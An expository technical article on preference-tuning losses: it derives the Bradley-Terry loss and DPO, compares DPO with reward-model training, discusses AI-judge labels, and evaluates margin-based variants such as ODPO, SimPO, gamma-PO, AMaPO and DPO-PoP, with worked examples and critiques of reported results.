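# Preference losses trained on AI feedback, from language models to image generators

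## How pairwise preferences become a training loss

Preference tuning is a late stage in training many generative models, including chatbots and image generators. It starts once the model, or generator, can write fluent text or draw plausible pictures. The generator produces two outputs for the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training shifts the generator towards outputs like it. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judge is a person, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is another AI model. Researchers use the name RLAIF even for methods that involve no reinforcement learning.

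Developers collect comparisons because they are easy to give. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. But a comparison holds only one bit of information, and it does not show how much better the preferred answer is. To train on comparisons, developers have to turn them into a quantity that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, can reduce. Most preference tuning does this with the same formula or a close variant.

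### From a choice to a loss

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater chooses GPT-4's answer. This choice becomes a preference pair for training, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The pair does not include how much better the preferred answer was, or why.

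The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the missing scale by assumption. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The right side depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to another answer's reward. The model is also a strong simplification. It cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it treats disagreement between raters with opposed tastes as noise in measurements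 of a single scale.

Given the model, the loss follows from maximum likelihood: choose the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, that means minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Suppose the current rewards put the preferred answer ahead by $\Delta = 1.2$. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of about 0.77, and the loss is $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26. The size of the loss's slope, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, determines how strongly this pair affects the parameter update. Here it is about 0.23, which is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice.

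| Reward difference | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −1.2 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

So pairs that the model already ranks as labeled teach it little. A pair with a difference of 4 gets about a fiftieth of the weight of one with a difference of −4. Most of the training signal comes from pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label, which is efficient if the labels are right. If a label is wrong, it gets a large weight for as long as the model ranks the pair correctly.

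The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so for a pair with a single label, a larger difference always lowers the loss and no finite difference minimizes it. With repeated labels, the minimum can be finite. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 77 choose the first, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 1.2, where the sigmoid equals 0.77. At that point, the 77 labels each push the difference up with a weight of 0.23, and the other 23 each push it down with a weight of 0.77, so the two effects cancel. Real datasets usually hold one label per pair. In practice, rewards stay finite because similar pairs with conflicting labels share the same parameters and because developers stop training early. An argument about DPO below depends on this detail.

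### Two uses of the same loss

The rewards in the formula can come from a separate network, the reward model. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version as $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model) and $\eta$ is a list of weights. If $\phi$ is held fixed, minimising the loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' summaries, but in practice developers train the whole network.

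The trained reward model can score answers that no judge has seen. Reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the generator so that its answers earn higher scores. This route takes two training runs, and during the second the generator must keep writing new answers for the reward model to score.

The alternative is to apply the loss to the generator itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this, DPO, which needs no reward model and no sampling during training. It works like ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of preference pairs. The loss needs rewards, but a generator outputs probabilities, so the derivation of DPO expresses rewards in terms of probabilities.

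### Deriving DPO

DPO begins from the objective that the reinforcement-learning stage already uses. For one prompt, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before preference tuning. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are by averaging $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ over answers that the generator produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the generator could drift towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

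Both terms are averages over the generator's answers, so they fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is nearly a KL divergence itself. The only obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that the generator cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best generator is

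$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward difference is 1.2. With $\beta=1$, the odds of the preferred answer grow by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, about 3.3, and its probability rises to 0.77. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is about 11 and the probability rises to 0.92.

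For real text the formula is exact but impractical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. The trick is to run it backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical for both answers. Subtraction removes it. Replacing the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the generator under training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

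$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the same log-sigmoid as before, but the reward is now $\beta$ times the increase in an answer's log-probability since training began. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair. For a language model, each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time). Diffusion image generators can't compute an image's log-probability as easily, so the diffusion form of DPO needs a substitute.

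At the first step the generator equals the reference model, so every reward difference is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. With their default $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward difference of 1.2 requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. If the two answers total 300 tokens, changing each token's probability by about 4% is enough.

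### When DPO and reward-model training agree

DPO ties the reward to the generator's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, there is a generator whose log-ratios match it up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, and so cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The proof requires that the reference model give every answer a probability above zero and that $\beta$ be above zero. It also assumes that the generator can assign any probabilities to answers, like a table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer. A neural network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so it may not be able to represent the matching generator.

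In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with two-stage training, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty. The two methods reach the same result if the reward network can represent the true reward and the generator can represent the optimum. If only the generator is too limited, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better, because it learns the correct reward and then finds the best generator available. Giving DPO fresh pairs during training does not reliably close the gap. If only the reward network is too limited, the order reverses, because two-stage training optimises a distorted reward, while DPO doesn't fit a separate reward network. This case is realistic; Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT work paired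 a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter generator. If both networks are too limited, neither method is better in general.

Reward models and DPO also differ when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $k\log d/n$ after $n$ samples, whereas DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, the numerators are about 83 and 4,096. Because the task is designed to favour the reward model, it shows that a large gap is possible but gives little evidence of the gap's usual size.

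DPO can lower the average reward of a generator that is too limited to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO effectively looks for the closest match to the true reward among the rewards the generator can express, and that "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the generator's single adjustable parameter can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. Almost all the preference pairs compare the first answer with the third. Because the first is better, DPO raises its probability, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. With $\beta=10$, the probabilities go from a third each to roughly 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward falls from 2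 to about 1.97.

The labels in that example were not at fault, since they followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and were unlimited in number. According to Gopalan and colleagues, two-stage training cannot lower the average reward in this way. An example with only three answers cannot show how often this problem occurs in large language models, but it does show that the choice of which answers to compare matters, and developers control that choice.

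Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate a failure somewhere else, in the quality of the reference model. Go back to the prompt with two possible answers, but let the reference model give the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9. A reward difference of 1.2 with $\beta=1$ again multiplies the odds by 3.3. That lifts the preferred answer only to 0.27. The best generator, by the RLHF objective's own standard, still writes the rejected answer most of the time. This happens whenever

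$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} \le -\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if no pair in the data meets this condition. They argue that when a pair does meet it, RLHF settles at a compromise that still favours the rejected answer, while the DPO loss keeps falling however much the preferred answer gains. But DPO's gradient shrinks as the preferred answer gains. If the reference model's log-ratio for a pair is −47 and $\beta=0.1$, the weight on that pair drops from 0.5 to about 0.01 by the time the generator gives both answers equal probability. Training can therefore stall at a low loss while the generator still gives the rejected answer more probability.

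The argument does not fully support the theorem. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues grant that replacing rewards with log-ratios is valid whichever answer the optimum favours. The disagreement they describe arises because the loss has no finite minimum, which is true for any pair whose labels all favour the same answer, including pairs that easily satisfy their condition. If the labels instead follow Bradley-Terry proportions, with 77 favouring one answer and 23 the other, the DPO loss has a finite minimum. In the two-answer example, this minimum is at 0.27, the same value that RLHF reaches. Gopalan and colleagues include both label orders in the loss in this way, and they need no condition on the reference model when the generator is flexible enough to reach the optimum.

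The remaining criticism applies to both RLHF and DPO, which reward improvement over the reference model even if the trained model still favours the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF has this problem too, but argue that an RLHF developer can see the trade-off and adjust $\beta$ or the reward model, whereas DPO's loss curve doesn't reveal the problem. That seems overstated, since DPO already computes the probabilities of both answers and a developer can plot them.

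The situation is common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, Yang and colleagues found it in 45.5% of the pairs in a public dataset. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, while the correction $\Delta/\beta$ averaged 0.20. That average implies reward differences of around 0.02, which would make the choices almost random under Bradley-Terry, so the reward scores were probably not on the right scale. Rescaling them would do little to fix the optimum, though, because even a difference of 1.2 would give a correction of only 12, which is still small beside 47. A better reason for caution is that the log-ratios are totals over whole answers. A longer answer usually has a lower total probability whatever its quality, so part of the 45.5% may reflect length more than the reference model's errors in ranking quality.

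They also deliberately damaged reference models by training them on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remainder. The share of pairs in the problem region rose from 52.9% to 56.8% and then 60.0%. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline system. These scores are poor, but they do not fall steadily as the damage increases. Each successive generator also started out worse and had fewer pairs to learn from, which could explain the results without any flaw in the loss. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose subtracting a margin from the reward difference inside the sigmoid.

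### Where an AI judge enters

This algebra is the same whether a person or a model chose the preferred output. The first DPO experiments relied partly on machine labels and used the loss above unchanged. For a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. A sentiment classifier then scored the continuations, and the more positive one in each of the six possible pairs became the preferred output.

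Replacing human raters with an AI judge changes what the loss estimates. In both cases, training moves the fitted reward difference towards the value whose sigmoid equals the probability that the rater picks one answer over the other, but with AI labels that probability is the judge's. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the judge picks B 70% of the time, perhaps because B is longer. The human choices correspond to a reward difference of 0.41 in A's favour, and the judge's choices to 0.85 in B's favour. Collecting more AI labels reduces the noise around the judge's value but doesn't move the estimate towards the human one. DPO and reward-model training still agree under the same conditions, but they now agree about the judge's preferences.

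An AI judge can also be too consistent for the formula to work well. When a crowd splits 77 to 23 on a pair, the split shows that the call was fairly close. A judge with its randomness switched off gives the same verdict every time on the same input, so all the labels on a pair agree and no finite difference in scores minimizes the loss. Soft labels restore the information about how close the call was by recording the judge's verdict as a probability.

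The use of AI labels for this purpose, and the name RLAIF, go back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted a chatbot that avoids harmful answers without paying people to label harm. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary English, one of which was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". For each comparison, they drew a principle at random and gave a language model the conversation, the principle and two candidate answers as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities the model assigned to the two options became the label.

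This produced 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues kept human judgement, using 135,296 comparisons by people. They trained a single reward model on the mixture, and they describe the pipeline from that point as "exactly the same as RLHF". The resulting score combines people's judgements of whether an answer helps with a language model's judgements, based on 16 short instructions, of whether it harms. Rewriting an instruction changes the language model's probabilities, and therefore the target of the loss, without any new human labelling. Bai and colleagues gave the speed of such changes as one reason for using the method. They also acknowledged that they had chosen the 16 instructions in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

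## Adding a margin to the reward difference

Plain DPO does not distinguish a narrow win from a clear one, because it receives only a winner and a loser for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of answers to a question about relieving work stress. In the first pair, weekend hiking, with a reward of 0.9, beats stretching during breaks, with 0.8. In the second, sharing worries with friends or family, at 0.8, beats getting drunk, at 0.1. If the generator's current reward difference is the same for both pairs, DPO gives them the same weight, even though a rater would be much more likely to reverse the first preference than the second.

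Several variants of DPO subtract a target margin from the reward difference, so that a pair keeps a large weight until the preferred output's reward is well above the other's. The variants differ mainly in how they set the margin.

### Why the difference keeps growing

The DPO loss has no finite minimum for a pair with a single label, so training keeps pushing the rewards of the two answers apart. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues argued DPO can therefore be too weakly regularised and converge on a generator that always gives the same answer. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that is lowest when the reward difference is 1/2. If a pair's difference is 1.2, IPO reduces it towards 1/2.

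IPO uses the same target for every pair, though. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal on near-ties and weakens it on clear wins. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned IPO and DPO on four generators, and IPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 3 to 7 points lower than DPO's.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that limiting the reward difference between two answers still does not control the probability of either. Suppose that, with $\beta=0.1$, training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 22. The reward difference is $0.1\times(22-10)=1.2$ and the loss is 0.26, as in the running example, but the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to answers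 outside the pair, which the label contains no information about.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To produce it, they used prompts that state an opinion and call for a one-word reply, trained each model to give the preferred word, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target does not prevent the effect.

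Their explanation starts with how a language model picks a word. The model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next word by the inner product of that vector and the word's own vector. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction cancels what they share, probably including much of what makes the words negative. The remaining direction may be closer to "Yes" than to "No".

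For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. It sums the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall in likelihood. DPO training that was meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented this and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer.

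Pairs with AI labels are prone to this problem because developers often draw both candidates from the same generator, which tends to make them similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes the similarity to how developers build current preference datasets, and finds that the likelihood of preferred answers also falls on test data.

### Shifting the loss or weighting it

With a target margin $m$, the loss for one pair becomes

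$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

In the running example, the reward difference $\Delta$ is 1.2. Subtracting a margin of 1.0 reduces the sigmoid's input to 0.2, which raises the loss from about 0.26 to about 0.60 and the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.23 to 0.45. The generator still ranks the pair correctly, but the pair's weight is now close to the 0.5 that a pair with zero reward difference would have without a margin.

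The word "target" is slightly misleading, because the weight is still 0.5 when the difference reaches the margin and keeps shrinking smoothly beyond it. For a pair with a single label, there is still no finite difference that minimizes the loss. A margin inside the log-sigmoid therefore doesn't stop the difference from growing endlessly or the likelihood from falling. It also means that the sigmoid of the fitted difference no longer matches the share of raters who chose the answer. If 77 of 100 raters choose the same answer and every label has a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 1.9 instead of 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.9 is 0.87.

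Developers can also use the strength of a preference to multiply the loss, as in $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$. This is equivalent to repeating the clear wins in the data. The two approaches affect different pairs, as the gradient weights for $m=2$ show:

| Reward difference | Plain loss | Margin of 2 | Loss multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
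| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A margin barely affects a badly misranked pair, whose weight is already close to its maximum of 1. It mainly prolongs training on pairs that the generator already ranks correctly. Multiplying the loss by 2 doubles the gradient on every pair, so most of the extra gradient goes to misranked pairs, which already have the largest weights.

### Margins from a judge's scores

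When a judge scores each output, the gap between the scores is an obvious source for the margin. Similarly, for Llama 2, Meta had human raters grade each choice on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", then turned the grades into margins for its reward models. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on answers that were clearly different.

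Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, apply the idea to DPO. Their method, ODPO, sets

$$m=\alpha\, f(s_w-s_l)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, $f$ is an increasing function, and the scaling factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the margin. With $\alpha=0$, ODPO is plain DPO.

The loss can be derived by adding independent random noise to each answer's reward, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The difference between the two noisy rewards then follows a logistic distribution centered on $\Delta$, the difference without noise. The cumulative curve of the standard logistic distribution is the sigmoid $\sigma$, so the probability that the preferred answer has the higher noisy reward is $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that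 its noisy reward is higher by more than $m$ is $\sigma(\Delta-m)$, and the negative logarithm of this is the margin loss.

This derivation suits a judge who reports that one answer won by at least $m$. But a judge who scores two answers 8 and 5 reports something more specific, a win of about 3. Under the same noise model, the likelihood of a gap of exactly 3 is highest at $\Delta=3$ and falls on both sides, so a loss built on it would be lowest at $\Delta=3$. ODPO uses only the weaker statement, so its loss, like DPO's, keeps decreasing as $\Delta$ grows.

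Amini and colleagues first repeated the film-review test of Rafailov and colleagues. They used the same sentiment classifier to pick the winners, set the margins and score the trained generators. With 5,000 pairs, ODPO reached an average reward of 0.76 and DPO 0.72, at similar KL divergences from the reference model (0.35 and 0.39). With 10,000 pairs, ODPO reached a reward of 0.89 at a divergence of 18.7, and DPO reached 0.86 at 32.3. In a second experiment, on toxic text, ODPO cut the toxicity of GPT-Neo 2.7B almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it, though DPO came closer to ODPO with 10,000 pairs.

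ODPO did best when $f$ was the logarithm. To reach a reward of 0.8 on the film reviews, it needed a KL divergence of about 0.4 with the logarithm and about 1 with the raw gap. But the logarithm of a gap below 1 is negative, and a negative margin relaxes the loss. In the film-review test, two continuations with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5 points, so their margin is −0.7 or lower. Continuations with opposite sentiments differ by 1 to 2 points, which gives a margin between 0 and 0.7. The gains may therefore come as much from relaxing the loss on near-ties as from requiring a larger reward difference on clear wins.

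The third experiment used people's ratings of Reddit post summaries on a seven-point scale. A one-point win gets a margin of zero, as in plain DPO, and a six-point win gets about 1.8. GPT-4 then compared summaries from the two trained generators on 100 posts. It preferred ODPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. Chance alone moves each figure by about 5 points, so only the 62% stands out.

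### A constant margin

Without scores, developers can give every pair the same margin. Meng and colleagues do so in SimPO, which also replaces DPO's reward with

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so the reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. Without the division by length, the loss would have to inflate the probabilities of long text whenever the preferred answer is the longer one, because total log-probability usually falls as answers get longer. SimPO also needs no reference model, which cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

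Meng and colleagues also wanted the reward to match the quantity that guides generation, which is roughly the average log-probability. DPO's reward often does not match it. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the generator gave the rejected answer a higher average log-probability than the preferred one.

The recommended $\beta$ is 2 to 2.5, and the recommended margin is 0.5 to 1.5. With $\beta=2$ and a margin of 1, the reward difference reaches the margin when the geometric mean of the preferred answer's token probabilities is about 1.65 times that of the rejected answer's.

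The main experiments used AI labels. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B wrote five answers to each prompt from the UltraFeedback dataset, and a ranking model called PairRM picked the best and worst. For the base versions, Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback's existing pairs. SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases: by 22.0% to 18.2% and 44.7% to 40.3% for the two Llama models, and by similar amounts for Mistral. For the Mistral models, they also removed one component at a time:

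| Length-corrected win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with a margin of zero | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |

The margin added 4.7 points for the base model but only 1.2 for the instruction-tuned one. Dividing by length added far more in both cases.

When Meng and colleagues increased the margin in SimPO, the trained model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The likelihood of the preferred answers also dropped. One would expect this from a loss that depends only on the reward difference, because a generator can get better at telling good answers from bad ones while getting worse at writing good ones.

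### Margins that follow the generator's progress

Two methods set a separate margin for each pair from the generator's own current reward difference, and they do it in opposite directions.

Sun and colleagues raise the margin for pairs that the generator already separates widely and lower it for pairs with a small reward difference, reasoning that the labels on near-ties are less reliable. Their method, gamma-PO, recalculates the margins for each batch to reduce the loss, which lowers them most for pairs with small or negative differences. A penalty on uneven margins keeps them from collapsing.

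Gamma-PO was added to SimPO on four language models, with labels from a reward model called ArmoRM. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.1 points for Llama-3, 1.9 for Mistral, 1.1 for Gemma-2 and 5.7 for Qwen2.5. The standard error of a single win rate was about 1.4 points, so only the Qwen2.5 gain is clear. The gains were larger on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4, where they ranged from 2.2 to 6.7 points.

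If gamma-PO works by discounting unreliable labels, its advantage should grow as labels get worse. Sun and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random in the Mistral data:

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with gamma-PO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. Gamma-PO stays ahead at each noise level, but its lead does not grow as noise increases, so the test gives little support to the claim that it is more robust to noise.

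Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that training wastes effort on pairs that the generator already ranks correctly. Their margin depends on how far a pair's reward difference falls below the batch mean $\mu$, measured in standard deviations $s$:

$$\gamma=\max\left(\frac{\mu-\Delta}{s}\,\mu,\ 0\right),\qquad m=\begin{cases}\beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma=0\end{cases}$$

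The exponential makes AMaPO's margin jump at the batch average. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and $\beta$ is 3, which is about the best value Deng and colleagues found. A pair with a difference of 1.1 gets no margin and a weight of 0.25, while a pair with a difference of 0.9 gets a margin of 3.3 and a weight of 0.92.

AMaPO achieved a higher length-corrected win rate than SimPO on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The gains ranged from 1.4 points for instruction-tuned Llama to 4.4 for base Llama. The evidence for AMaPO's design is mixed. When Deng and colleagues removed the rule that sets the margin to zero for well-ranked pairs, the base Llama model's score fell from 26.3% to 22.3%, but the instruction-tuned model's rose from 46.1% to 48.6%.

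A pair that the generator misranks may be mislabelled, or it may be what the generator needs to learn, and the generator's own rewards are not enough to tell which. Gamma-PO should do better when the labels on misranked pairs are mostly wrong, and AMaPO when they are mostly right. The published results do not test this, because the two papers used labels from different judges and did not compare their methods with each other. Neither margin uses new information from the judge about how strong a preference is.

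### Comparing preferences with each other

Chittepu and colleagues do get that information from the judge, but without scores. They show the judge two preference pairs and ask in which one the preferred answer wins more clearly. The reward difference of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}}-\Delta_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

Chittepu and colleagues treat $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number during training, because otherwise the generator could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also restrict the margins to between 0 and 10 and compute them with a slowly updated copy of the generator, because unlimited margins made training unstable.

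They compared this method, DPO-PoP, with other uses of preference strength on Llama-3.2-3B and UltraFeedback, where the scores come from language models. In the full-data experiment, the score gaps determined which preference counted as stronger. In a smaller one with 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 decided. A reward model called UltraRM compared each generator's answers with those of plain DPO, and accuracy is the share of test pairs that the generator's rewards rank as labelled:

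| Use of preference strength | Win rate, full data | Accuracy, full data | Win rate, 5,000 pairs | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | – | 71.2% | – | 62.8% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9% | 71.2% | 53.1% | 61.5% |
| Score gap as margin | 61.3% | 71.9% | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| Score gap as weight | 53.7% | 72.1% | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| DPO-PoP, random pairing | 62.4% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

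Using the score gap as a margin is ODPO without the logarithm. It produced better answers than using the same gap as a weight, though weighting gave slightly better accuracy. With 5,000 pairs, the score margin raised the win rate but lowered accuracy below that of plain DPO. On the full data, the margin also beat the weight under a second reward model unrelated to UltraFeedback, by 62.8% to 57.6%.

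However, the advantage of margins over weights depends on how long training lasts. After two passes through the data instead of one, the win rate with score margins fell to 56.1%, while the win rate with weights rose to 59.5%. DPO-PoP, which makes about as many parameter updates in one pass as those runs made in two, still had a higher win rate than either, at 62.4%.

When Chittepu and colleagues matched every preference with two weaker ones instead of pairing preferences at random, accuracy on the full data jumped to 80.0%, but the win rate fell to 57.8%. Accuracy improved on close calls but dropped on clear wins.

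### When score gaps mislead

A preference label depends only on which score is higher, while a margin also depends on the size of the gap. If a judge doubles all its scores, every label stays the same but every raw margin doubles, so $\alpha$ must be retuned for each judge. If a judge gives almost every pair a 7 and an 8, the margin is effectively constant. A judge that overrates long answers does more harm, because its largest margins may fall on its worst mistakes. If such a judge prefers the wrong answer and training has already given that answer a reward lead of 1.2, plain DPO reduces the pair's weight to 0.23. With a margin of 3, the weight is still 0.86, so the generator keeps learning the mistake.

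Some evidence suggests that the gaps in UltraFeedback carry information. Margins based on them beat a constant margin of 1 by about six points on the full data. Part of that difference could come from the average size of the margins. Shuffling the same margins among the pairs would be a cleaner test. Chittepu and colleagues ran something close to this for DPO-PoP, flipping half of the strength judgements at random so that they carried no information. Win rates fell, so the judgements had been contributing to them. The 80.0% accuracy did not fall, which suggests that it came from how the researchers chose the comparisons rather than from information about strength.

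It is less certain how well the score gaps track the strength of people's preferences. After Chittepu and colleagues removed ties, GPT-4.1 and the UltraFeedback scores agreed on which of two preferences was stronger in only 75.4% of cases, and both measures come from language models. ODPO's clearest gains came in tests where the same classifier set the margins and graded the results, so the score gap was certain to measure what the test rewarded. ODPO's advantage over plain DPO was small and inconsistent in the summarization experiment, the only one of these experiments that took its margins from people's ratings.

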